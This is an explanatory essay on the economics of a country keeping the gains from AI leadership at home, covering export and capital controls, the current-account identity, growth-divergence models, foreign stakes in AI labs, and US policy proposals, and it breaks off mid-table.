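# Could a Country That Leads in AI Keep the Gains to Itself, and How Would Others Respond?

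## What there is to fence off, and the tools for doing it

A country ring-fences an activity when it uses legal barriers on money, goods, technology or ownership to keep the gains from that activity at home. Governments have tried this for centuries. Britain once banned the export of its industrial machines and the emigration of workers who knew how to build them, and in June 2026 the United States cut foreigners off from two of its AI models. Many states have also used capital controls, which are rules or taxes that limit the movement of money or the ownership of assets across a border, but most of these were meant instead to stop savings from leaving the country in a crisis.

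AI revives the question because so few countries produce it. Private investment in American AI exceeded $109bn in 2024, nearly twelve times the Chinese figure, according to Stanford University data cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. Chinese state spending narrows that gap. The World Bank found that high-income countries, with 17% of the world's people, account for 87% of notable AI models. A firm that sells what few others can supply earns an economic rent, a profit above what it needs to stay in business. If one country's firms came to earn most of the world's AI rents, its government might well want to keep that money at home, and other governments would want a share.

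### How gains from AI cross a border

Probably the largest part of the gains from AI goes to customers. Someone who pays $20 for a service worth $50 to them is $30 better off, and economists call that difference consumer surplus. When the customer lives abroad, so does the surplus. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, said that nearly 80% of Claude's consumer use was outside the United States, as Malay Mail (2025) reported.

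Consumers appear to gain much more from AI chatbots than firms earn from them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a sum drawn at random between $1 and $500. The average user wanted $124.50. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172bn a year, against estimated worldwide consumer revenue of $14.2bn. The real gap is narrower, because the revenue figure is a mid-2025 forecast that leaves out business customers. The surplus is also unevenly spread, as half the users would have given up chatbots for about $11. Still, a large gap fits older evidence the paper cites from the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators kept only around 3% of the social returns from the major technologies of the later twentieth century. The surplus had grown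 to $183bn by July 2026, according to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that updates the survey.

Profits are the more visible route. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models it with a single number, the share of a country's AI that foreigners own, and sends the income from that share abroad. The paper focuses on a country behind the frontier, which loses AI income to foreign owners. A leading country receives such income, but it also loses a smaller amount because foreigners hold shares in its AI companies.

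Foreign governments can also tax some of the gains. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) simulated an economy in which local firms pay a licence fee to a foreign owner of AI. Taxes on corporate profits, robots or computing largely missed that fee. Only a levy at source captured it, either a tax on the AI revenue earned in the country (a digital services tax) or a withholding tax on the fee as it crosses the border. Wossnig presents these results as conditional on the model's assumptions, which include a rent fixed at about an eighth of output. *Position* (2026) argues for a related measure, the token tax, which is a charge on the small units of text by which AI firms meter use. It argues that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries unless usage-based taxes benefit countries without chips as well as those with them.

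The last route is the spread of know-how through trade, copying, hiring and theft, which economists call technological diffusion. It involves no payment. Some firms, many of them Chinese, also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Diffusion is harder to reverse than a missed tax, because a government can tax next year's profits but cannot take back a method that a rival has learned.

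### Four kinds of fence

An export control bars firms from selling certain goods, technology or services abroad, or requires them to get a licence first. It hinders foreign customers and, where having the product helps people copy it, foreign imitators too.

An outflow control stops or taxes money leaving the country. It might, for instance, bar residents from buying foreign shares or companies from sending dividends to owners abroad. An inflow control stops or taxes foreigners who want to buy or hold assets in the country. In an extreme case, Switzerland in the 1970s charged foreigners 40% a year for keeping francs in Swiss banks, according to *The Economic Effects of Capital Controls* (Ehrlich and Hauver, 1985), a paper for the US Congress.

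A tax on foreign owners, by contrast, lets them in and takes part of what they earn. The line between such a tax and an inflow control is blurred. The Swiss charge, for example, was formally a levy on foreign depositors, but it was set very high to keep them away.

### Who gains from $100bn of exports

An invented example shows what each tool can and cannot do. Suppose a country's AI firms sell services abroad for $100bn a year. Supplying them costs $40bn, including a normal return to investors, and the buyers value them at $160bn. Foreigners own a fifth of the firms' shares.

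The buyers then gain $60bn (160 minus 100). The firms make a profit of $60bn (100 minus 40), of which $12bn belongs to foreign shareholders. Foreigners therefore gain $72bn from the trade, and the home country gains $48bn.

| Yearly gains, $bn | Foreign buyers | Foreign shareholders | Foreign governments | Home country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fence | 60 | 12 | 0 | 48 | 120 |
| Home government takes all profit due to foreign shareholders | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 120 |
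| Foreign governments tax the sales at 10%, prices unchanged | 60 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| Home government bans the exports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A complete block on foreign owners' profits recovers at most $12bn, a sixth of what foreigners gain. If the government only forbids firms to pay dividends abroad, the foreigners still own their shares and the money. To get the full $12bn, the government has to confiscate the profits or tax them at 100%, which it can do only once before investors take notice. Ehrlich and Hauver describe the likely effects in a milder case. When a country shuts out foreign savings, its own borrowers compete for a smaller pool, so interest rates rise and firms invest less. This is a serious objection for the AI industry, which spends heavily on data centres.

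An export ban destroys both the buyers' $60bn and the firms' $60bn, leaving the home country $48bn worse off than if it had done nothing.

Some export controls may still be worthwhile, because the example leaves out military advantage and what a country's other industries could earn if they had the best AI and their foreign competitors did not. In purely economic terms, a ban pays if that exclusive use is worth more than $48bn a year to the home country and remains worth that much while foreign buyers look for another supplier.

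The fences also interfere with each other. An export ban leaves no foreign earnings for a profit fence to capture. A harsh profit fence gives foreign investors a reason to fund a rival's AI industry, which shortens the time an export control is useful. If the government allows exports and fences only the money, it faces an arithmetic problem.

### Why a surplus has to go abroad

A country's current account is, roughly, what it earns from abroad minus what it pays abroad: exports less imports, plus net income from investments and transfers. The accounting rule that governs it appears in the IMF's *Selected Issues in Integrated Balance of Payments and International Investment Position Analysis*, a chapter of the manual that national statisticians follow:

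current account balance + capital account balance = financial account balance

The capital account, which records items such as debt forgiveness, is usually small. The financial account records the change in residents' claims on foreigners minus the change in foreigners' claims on residents. So a country that sells more abroad than it buys must end the year with more net claims on the rest of the world than it had at the start.

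For example, suppose an AI firm sells $1m of services to a bank in Frankfurt. If the firm is paid in euros, it holds a deposit in Europe. If it is paid in its own currency, the bank must already have held that currency, so a foreigner's claim on the home country shrinks. If the firm sells its euros to someone else at home, that person holds the claim on Europe instead. Only a purchase from abroad removes that claim.

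In the earlier example of $100bn of AI exports, $88bn remains after the firms pay $12bn to foreign shareholders. The country can spend it on imports such as cars, foreign holidays and machinery. Otherwise, somebody in the country must acquire $88bn of foreign assets or buy back that much of what foreigners own at home. If the government forbids all purchases of foreign assets, the country can run an export surplus only until foreigners have no assets there left to sell.

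The same chapter also expresses the current account as national saving minus domestic investment. A government that wants AI money to stay must therefore persuade its people to spend it or find enough worthwhile investments at home to absorb it.

China's 2025 accounts show the identity on a large scale. China ran a current account surplus of $735bn, and a net $774bn flowed out through the financial account, according to *China’s current account surplus hit an all-time high last year* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute on emerging economies. Such figures never match exactly, because statisticians miss some transactions. Chinese residents and the Chinese state together held about $11.8tn of foreign assets at the end of the year. Restricting private outflows had only changed who held them. Asialink's *Where is China’s trillion-dollar trade surplus going?* explains that until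 about 2012, Chinese firms had to sell their foreign earnings to state banks, and the central bank bought foreign government bonds instead. Its reserves rose by nearly $300bn a year between 2002 and 2011.

The rule holds in reverse for a country in deficit. In 1984 the United States had a current account deficit of $101.5bn and took in about $100bn of foreign capital, by Ehrlich and Hauver's figures. Booming AI exports would first shrink such a country's deficit. It would have to decide where to put a surplus only once its overall current account had turned positive.

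### How others answer, and how to judge a fence

People and governments that are fenced out can respond in five ways. One is to substitute, by building or buying an alternative. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that France announced in early 2026 that its government offices would phase out some Microsoft products and other American platforms in favour of domestic ones. AI users can switch faster. After the Chinese firm DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese chatbots' share of visits to AI chatbot sites worldwide rose by ten percentage points to 13% in two months, though it later settled near 6%.

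Foreigners can evade restrictions. For example, a foreigner barred from opening a bank account can have a resident open one in the resident's name. Ehrlich and Hauver thought the dollar was especially hard to fence off because banks outside the United States, beyond the reach of American regulators, also took deposits and made loans in dollars.

Several countries control supplies that they could restrict in retaliation. China dominates the mining and processing of rare earths and has used export controls on them as leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan produces roughly 90% of certain chemicals that chipmakers need. Countries without such a chokepoint can still tax, and Wossnig's levies at source are designed for them.

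Other countries can also bargain. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have become sought-after partners by offering land, energy and money for data centres. India has sided with Washington on some issues and Beijing on others, and each will want India to commit to its AI platforms.

Magud, Reinhart and Rogoff (2011), in *Capital Controls*, found that the studies they reviewed defined success in different ways. To address this, they assessed more than thirty studies on the same four criteria, which were whether the controls reduced the volume of capital flows, shifted those flows towards longer-term investment, eased pressure on the exchange rate, and gave the central bank more freedom to set policy. None of these criteria covers whether the country kept more of the profits from an industry it led. Governments had seldom imposed capital controls for that purpose, so researchers had little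 reason to measure it.

We need broader questions to judge fences as different as a ban on machines and a tax on deposits. What was the aim? What happened to the thing the government was trying to stop? How much of the controlled flow leaked in or out by another route? How did others respond? How did the fence harm the country that built it?

West Germany's capital controls of 1970 to 1973, which Ehrlich and Hauver describe, show how the questions apply. The government wanted to slow the inflow of foreign money so that it could regain control of credit and avoid inflation. It began by making banks hold extra reserves against foreigners' deposits. This had little effect, and between January 1970 and May 1971 the inflow far outweighed the fall in domestic credit. Money still came in through intermediaries, and through German companies that borrowed abroad instead of at home. Banks and firms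 responded more than other states did, by evading the controls, often legally. The burden on the government was largely administrative. Officials added a new rule for each gap, until they were vetting foreign purchases of every kind of security and usually refusing permission to pay interest on foreigners' deposits. Late in 1973, with the mark floating and falling against the dollar, the government dropped most of the controls.

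Foreigners were eager to invest in West Germany, as they would be in a future AI leader but are not in countries in crisis. But West Germany was trying to keep their money out, and did not object to any profits they took home.

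## A scenario in which the AI leader outgrows everyone else

The example of $100bn in exports left out whatever a country might gain by having the best AI to itself. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought describes an extreme case in which that gain far exceeds the lost sales. He presents the essay as speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively, but it spells out what a country would have to achieve by keeping its AI to itself.

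### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their outputs stays constant. Davidson expects growth to speed up with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do the mental and physical work people do. A country could then use its output to build more of these workers, which would produce more output and so allow it to build still more. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

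He represents the feedback with one equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant that sets how strongly output raises the growth rate. The equation follows from assuming that a country's growth rate equals k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose k is 0.01, the leader starts with 0.6 of world output and everyone else together has 0.4.

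| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share | Leader's yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 69% | 1.5% |
| 150 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 86% | 6% |
| 165 | 60.00 | 1.18 | 98% | 60% |

In the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite just before year 167, so the equation can describe only a limited stretch of history. The leader gains most of its share late, once growth is very fast. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years before one country could account for nearly all of it. He finds it plausible that the best possible technology would allow output to double within weeks.

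The equation assumes that each economy grows from its own resources, with no trade and no ideas leaking out. Davidson drops these assumptions one at a time.

### Trade and foreign suppliers

Countries that trade with each other grow as a single bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded among themselves and excluded it, the American share would fall to 10% by year 100 under the same equation with k at 0.01. A country can outgrow such a bloc only if it starts with more than half of world output.

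Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70%. That figure makes sense if the ratio of American to foreign output rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3. He says China could also pass half if it led in AI, especially if the most advanced AI required a huge industrial build-out.

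Forecasts for the kind of AI that exists today imply smaller effects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, collects estimates of how much AI will raise GDP. The highest ten-year figure for the United States is 45%. Even if American output rose by that much and no other country gained anything, the American share of world output would rise only from 25% to 33%. Without AGI, the United States would need partners to reach half, and together with its allies it already produces more than that.

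No country makes everything it needs, however. Without ASML, for example, the United States would have to work out for itself how to print advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it would soon recover if its economy were doubling every year. It could also threaten to stop trading to win a favourable deal, or withdraw from trade gradually.

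This reply assumes that both sides suffer equal damage. Suppose the leader has 60 units of output and the others have 40. If the leader loses two-thirds of its output and the others lose one-third, the leader has 20 units against their 27. It is now the smaller bloc, and under the equation it falls further behind. The leader therefore has to be no more dependent on foreigners than they are on it by the time it closes the border.

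### Copying, and the trouble with allies

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can copy it, which is one reason poorer countries have often grown faster than rich ones. He gives examples of how AI know-how spreads. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better the longer it computed, and this alone made similar systems much easier to build. When a firm sells access to a model, foreigners can train their own models on its answers. They can also buy a robot or a chip and take it apart.

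Even without copying, much of the new industry might grow up abroad. AGI would supply plenty of cognitive labor, but production also takes factories, raw materials and physical labor, most of which are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots then build more robots in Germany. If a single American firm sold the AI, it could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain, but if several firms competed, the German manufacturers might keep most of it.

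He leaves open two ways American firms might still come out ahead. They could buy foreign factories over time, which would bring profits home but leave the factories where the host government could tax them. They could also instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy, but this private restriction would work only if every capable supplier adopted it.

The last objection is that potential allies might refuse to join a bloc because some of its members could later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson offers four answers: members may accept the risk, share an ideology that holds them together, use AI to make binding promises, or belong to one country whose government can prevent a split. He finds shared ideology and government power the most persuasive.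 But only a single country can rely on government power, and the bloc most likely to start with half of world output is an alliance.

Davidson concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted a temporary loss, and made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its lead might still fade once technology reached its limits and others caught up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He does not consider whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

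### When an early lead lasts

Davidson treats diffusion as something a government could try to stop. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, asks instead how strong diffusion must be to close a lead. The report models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, in how widely they use AI, and in the computing hardware they own. The leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months. After that, the gaps either shrink or reinforce one another.

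The simplest case has plentiful hardware. Call the quality gap x and the gap in use z. Each year they change as follows:

change in x = ax + bz

change in z = cx + dz

The number a is the rate at which the quality gap grows or shrinks by itself. If a is −0.14, copying alone halves the gap in about five years. If a is positive, the gap widens by itself because better AI speeds up AI research. The number b measures how much the leader learns from wider use, and c measures how far better AI leads to wider use. The number d is the rate at which the gap in use changes by itself, and it is negative when that gap closes. The lead dies out only if a + d is negative and a × d is larger than b × c.

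In Sytsma's illustration of stalled AI progress, a and d are both −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. The follower catches up because a × d (0.0625) is larger than b × c (0.005). In another illustration, a and d are both −0.2, which still means fast copying, but b and c are both 0.9. The lead grows because b × c (0.81) is now larger than a × d (0.04). When hardware is scarce, a different feedback loop can take over, in which the leader spends its extra income on more computing capacity and pulls further ahead.

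Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of the runs, the lead died out. In roughly half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster a year. In the remaining runs, the gap widened more slowly, and the leader was on average about 30% richer at the end.

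These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for a. He drew a evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five runs in eight, or some 2,500. In those runs, AI began by improving itself faster than others could copy it. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 1,942 came from this group, or nearly four in five of its members. The other 82 came from the remaining 1,500 or so runs, about one in twenty. Whether a run reached the gap therefore depended mostly on whether a was positive. The top of the range for a assumes that a quarter of the leader's faster software progress survives copying. If the true fraction is smaller, many of the extreme results would disappear.

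In the runs that produced the 100-fold gap, Sytsma also tested responses by the follower, starting once the leader was five times richer. The stronger policy slowed the leader's research and restricted its supply of hardware, as a country with a chokepoint in the chip industry might try to do. At its most forceful, this policy prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of the cases with it. A milder policy of keeping the leader's products out of other markets prevented the gap in at most 19% of cases without self-improving AI and 1% with it. Acting early generally helped more than acting forcefully. According to a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to the 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it.

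A follower that believed these results would want to disrupt the leader's supply chain before the lead became clear, and the leader would expect that. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also writing for RAND, warn that an all-out race driven by hopes of a lasting first-mover advantage poses serious national security risks for the United States itself. Sytsma's model cannot show how such a contest would go, because in the model the leader never retaliates and no third countries can supply either side.

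### Can copying keep up?

Whether a is positive depends partly on how fast secrets leak when AI systems do the research. One reply to Davidson is that secrecy would get easier. Today thousands of people know how a leading model works, and any of them can change jobs or talk to a spy. If AI systems did the research inside a guarded data centre, there would be hardly anyone to recruit or bribe. Copying products would also be too slow to matter. If engineers need a year to take a product apart and copy it, the copy is still useful when progress is slow. But if the leader is moving 100 times faster than usual, the copy will be behind by what would normally be a century of progress.

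Two things weaken this reply. Spies probably spread less knowledge than products and publications, which firms release deliberately to win customers. The argument about speed also assumes that the copiers are unaided humans, but if they have AI nearly as good as the leader's, they can copy faster too. The size of the gap between countries when research begins to speed up therefore matters a great deal. According to a Microsoft report quoted by the Council of Economic Advisers, seven countries had models among the world's top 200 in late 2025, and Israel, the last of them, was 11 months behind the United States. That lag is modest at the present pace, but at 100 times the pace it would equal about 90 years of progress at today's rate, if the follower could do nothing to shorten it.

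Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, believe that the lead is already eroding. They call an AGI windfall that one nation can keep to itself "a mirage", because open models and falling prices spread the gains to others. On OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of the traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Singapore has built its national model on Qwen, a Chinese model family from Alibaba. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that attempts to deny China technology, beginning with the controls on AI chips, pushed it to build cheaper models and give them away.

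The traffic figures are good evidence that buyers have alternatives, but weaker evidence about revenue. Developers who use a routing service are probably more sensitive to price than most customers, and a cheap model can carry much traffic and earn little. It is also hard to tell how fast Chinese firms would have advanced without the controls. But the two authors identify another leak, which Davidson does not discuss. More than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained in other countries, so barring foreigners from the technology would exclude many of the people who make it.

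They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose benefits depend on how widely industry uses it. Davidson is describing machines that replace workers altogether, and today's cheap open models do not show that rivals would keep pace with those. Sytsma's hardware loop can sustain a lead in income even as know-how spreads, but it did so in very few runs. The loop would not necessarily favour the United States. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that China has a hold on rare earths and is on course for some 45% of global manufacturing by 2030.

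### Would a leader choose the fence?

American policy at the start of 2026 leaned towards selling AI abroad. In a paper, the Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence, the gap that opened in the Industrial Revolution between countries that industrialised and those that did not. The Council finds clear leaders but makes no forecast. In a dataset covering only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, the United States had about 74% of the capacity in May 2025. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1% of AI use in 2024. The paper excludes AGI and does not address whether a lead would reinforce itself.

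Its account of American aims is more definite. The administration seeks "global dominance through technology exports", and cites a European promise to buy $40bn of American AI chips as one of its successes. It has also formed Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members range from Japan to Qatar. A government that pursues dominance through exports wants foreigners to depend on its products, and must let them benefit from using them. Sytsma notes that this may help the leader, because a follower who can buy AI has less reason to build its own. The order of June 2026 contradicted the export strategy within five months.

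None of these works shows that a government weighing its own gains and losses would build a fence. Davidson assumes a complete fence in his equation, then argues in words about whether a government would maintain it. Sytsma fixes the rate of leakage in advance and leaves out trade in goods and services, so no one in the model decides what to sell. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue from recent events that a fence fails, but they don't model when one might succeed.

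Davidson's equation can be used to show why it is hard to make a case for the leader cutting itself off from trade. Suppose world output starts at 1, with the leader producing 0.6 and the others 0.4, and that they trade freely and so grow as one economy. With k at 0.01, that economy doubles in 50 years. If the leader keeps its 60% share, it then produces 1.2. Without trade, it would produce 0.86 in year 50 and would not reach 1.2 until year 83. Cutting itself off would raise its share of world output in year 50 from 60% to only 63%, and leave it 29% poorer than with trade. Trade would be the better choice even if copying cut the leader's share of the joint economy to 43%.

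In this model, a government that wants its people to be rich has no reason to close the border to trade. It would do so only if it cared more about its rank among countries than its income, perhaps because it feared a rival's army or expected growth to stop and leave a fixed stock of resources to divide. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this as things stand. Its AI companies would compete to sell abroad, Washington would have to block sales that raise American income, and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. He can imagine a small group seizing power and using obedient AI to control trade. But he thinks it is more likely that the United States and its allies would extend the existing chip controls and try to outgrow authoritarian countries together. The restrictions would then apply to countries outside the alliance, while the gains would still flow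 freely between its members.

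## Foreign shareholders and plans to keep AI profits at home

A country that keeps selling its AI abroad still loses part of the profits if foreigners own shares in the companies. In the United States, foreigners own about 18% to 40% of all corporate shares, depending on the measure.

### What foreigners own in the United States

A country's net international investment position is what its residents own abroad minus what foreigners own in that country. At the end of June 2026, Americans owned $46.97tn of assets abroad and foreigners owned $69.39tn of assets in the United States, so the American position was minus $22.42tn, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *International Investment Position* (2026).

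Borrowing explains only part of this gap. Brookings' *The United States and its creditors* attributes much of its growth since 2010 to rising American share prices, which made the shares that foreigners already owned more valuable. Higgins and Klitgaard of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York find that, between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025, price changes added $16tn to foreigners' assets in the United States but only $6tn to Americans' assets abroad (Liberty Street Economics, *Honey, Who Shrunk the U.S. Income Surplus?*, 2026). Over the same years, foreigners bought about $5.5tn more in the United States than Americans bought abroad. Higgins and Klitgaard used the Bureau's figures from May 2026, which put the gap at about $28tn at the end of 2025. The Bureau's September release shows a smaller gap, so the split between price changes and purchases may have changed too.

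In *The End of Privilege*, Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2025) used a model of international investment to study how the rise in share values affected Americans. They found that the effect on a representative American household, an average of all of them, was "quite negative", even though Americans own most of the shares.

In *Understanding the US net foreign asset position* (2025), an American Economic Association interview about the study, Atkeson says that workers' share of American corporate output has fallen by 8 to 10 percentage points over the past few decades, while owners' share has risen. Lower corporate taxes explain only a little of the owners' gain. He puts foreign ownership of American corporate equity at about 40%, so about 40% of any extra profit goes to foreigners.

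Suppose companies produce 100, pay 65 in wages and keep 35 in profit, and foreigners own 40% of them. Americans receive 65 in wages and 21 in profit, or 86 in all. If wages fall to 55 and profits rise to 45, Americans receive 55 plus 27, or 82. Shares are worth more, but Americans as a group have lost 4. If Americans owned all the companies, they would still receive 100, and the shift from wages to profits would only change how it was divided among them.

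AI could repeat this shift if it replaces workers, but it should also raise output. In the example, output would have to grow by about 5% to bring Americans back to 86. That is modest compared with the ten-year forecasts collected by the Council of Economic Advisers, the highest of which was 45%. Households that own no shares would do worse than the average, because they bear the fall in wages and get none of the profits. Atkeson and his colleagues studied American companies as a whole, with data up to 2023, so their result describes the economy that AI entered, not AI's effect on it.

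### Why estimates of foreign ownership differ

The lower figure, about 18%, counts only portfolio holdings, which are shares held by foreigners without a large stake in the company. Atkeson's 40% also counts foreign direct investment, which includes large minority stakes and whole subsidiaries, such as a Japanese carmaker's American factories. Higgins and Klitgaard put portfolio holdings at $22.3tn and direct investment at $20.3tn at the end of 2025. If the $22.3tn is 18% of all American shares, adding the $20.3tn raises the foreign share to about 34%. The remaining gap between 34% and 40% probably comes from the dates of the estimates and the companies that each total covers.

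For AI profits, the lower figure is the better starting point because it leaves out direct investment such as a foreign carmaker's factory, which earns no AI rent. With foreign ownership at 18%, output in the example above would have to rise by only about 2% for Americans to recover their loss. But the lower figure also leaves out the stakes of large foreign investors in some AI companies, because statisticians usually treat a holding with at least a tenth of the votes as direct investment, even if the holder does not control the company.

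The owners' nationality is also uncertain. Official figures record where the immediate holder is based, so the Cayman Islands, Ireland and Luxembourg appear to own enormous amounts of American assets that belong to investors elsewhere. This complicates any attempt to tax foreign owners by country.

### Foreign stakes in the leading AI labs

The largest known foreign stake in an American AI lab belongs to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. It put $30bn into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in three instalments between April and October 2026. This raised its total investment to $64.6bn and its stake to about 13%, according to a Chinese report on SoftBank's results, 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). At OpenAI's June valuation of $850bn, that stake would be worth about $110bn. OpenAI's next funding round may bring in more foreign money. In November, 界面's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元*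 (2026) reported that investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, expected to invest the most and had committed several billion dollars.

Anthropic's foreign backers include several state funds. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, put in more than $4.5bn over three funding rounds, and its stake was worth about $15bn when Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The Qatar Investment Authority joined the same three rounds, Zawya reported. GIC (2026) listed MGX and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, among the significant participants in the $65bn round of May 2026.

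These direct stakes may matter less than foreigners' indirect ownership. GIC's $15bn is about 1% of Anthropic, which was worth $1.5tn at its offer price, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026). Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that Amazon held 14.6% after the offering and Google 13.4%. If foreigners own 18% of each of those two companies, they indirectly own 5% of Anthropic, worth about $76bn. A government that removed all of Anthropic's direct foreign shareholders would not change that indirect stake.

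Foreign investors have much less control over Anthropic than their financial stake would suggest. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. The shares sold to big suppliers, including an investment arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, give a claim on profits but generally no vote. Anthropic did not design these rules to shut out foreigners, but they show that control is easier to keep at home than profits. American security reviews likewise can block a foreign investor who would gain influence over a sensitive company, but they seldom deal with dividends.

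### A charge on foreign purchases

In 2019 Senators Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a Market Access Charge, a fee on foreigners who buy American financial assets. The Federal Reserve would have adjusted the charge, aiming to balance the current account within five years.

The senators wanted a cheaper dollar. Foreigners must buy dollars before they can buy American assets, which raises the dollar's value and makes American exports more expensive. Byers and Ferry, writing for a lobby of domestic producers, defend the charge for the same reason in *US Capital Flow Management in the 1960s*. Their main precedent is the US tax on purchases of foreign securities from 1963 to 1974, though that tax was meant to limit money leaving the country rather than coming in.

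The charge has two weaknesses as a way to keep AI profits at home. It applies only to new purchases, so SoftBank and GIC would pay nothing on the shares they already own. It would also drive away traders but have little effect on long-term investors such as sovereign funds. A 1% charge lowers an investor's return by about a percentage point if they sell after a year, but by only about a tenth of a point a year if they hold for ten years.

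Foreigners could still buy whatever they liked if they paid the charge. Americans would bear some of the burden too, because discouraging foreign buyers lowers the price at which American owners can sell. The bill never came to a vote and lapsed when that Congress ended.

### Higher taxes on foreign holders

A plan to tax foreign holders more heavily got further. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed it as Section 899 of a large tax and spending bill. The section would have raised American taxes on investors, companies and governments from countries whose own taxes Congress considered unfair. The increase would have started at 5 percentage points and grown by 5 points a year to a maximum of 20. The Senate's draft capped it at 15. Congress's tax estimators expected the House version to raise about $116bn over ten years.

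The targets were taxes that fall heavily on American multinationals. They included the digital services tax, which is one of Wossnig's levies at source, and a rule in the 15% global minimum tax that lets a country collect more from a multinational's local business if the group pays too little tax elsewhere. Foreign shareholders would have paid more because of their own governments' tax policies, whatever they owned.

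Section 899 was a poor tool for reclaiming AI profits. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, whose state funds invest in the AI labs, appear to have had none of the taxes that would have triggered it, though Japan had legislated for one. The clause also worked by raising existing taxes, and the United States generally does not tax foreigners on profits from selling American shares. The paper gain of about $10bn that Singapore's GIC made on Anthropic would have escaped the higher taxes for both reasons.

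Wall Street lobbied against Section 899, warning that foreigners would sell American assets. The clause came out of the bill in late June 2025, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the other G7 countries had agreed to exempt American-owned multinationals from two main parts of the global minimum tax. The deal left digital services taxes alone, but Canada cancelled its own a few days after Bessent's announcement, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Congress passed the bill in July, and the Republican chairmen of its two tax committees said they would act if other countries went back on the agreement. In January 2026, a group of more than 140 countries adopted the arrangement.

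Section 899 therefore worked as a threat. It won lower foreign taxes for American companies without taking any money from foreign shareholders. By Atkeson's reasoning, those shareholders received part of the benefit, because they own part of the companies.

### Public stakes in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, released in June 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 50% on AI companies' stock, payable in shares. The tax would apply to firms with more than $200m a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Large companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. A seven-member public commission would vote the government's shares.

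In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Sanders's office estimated the fund's value at current share prices. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350bn, slightly more than $1,000 for everyone in America.

The tax would take shares from all holders in proportion to their holdings, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. A fund worth $7tn implies companies worth $14tn. If foreigners own 18% of those companies, they would lose about $1.3tn and American shareholders the other $5.7tn. More than four-fifths of the transfer would therefore be from some Americans to others.

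In the earlier example of $100bn in exports, the firms make $60bn a year in profit, of which $12bn belongs to foreigners. To compare the three proposals, suppose the firms pay out a quarter of their profits as dividends.

| Yearly share of profits, $bn | Foreign shareholders | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 12.0 | 48.0 |
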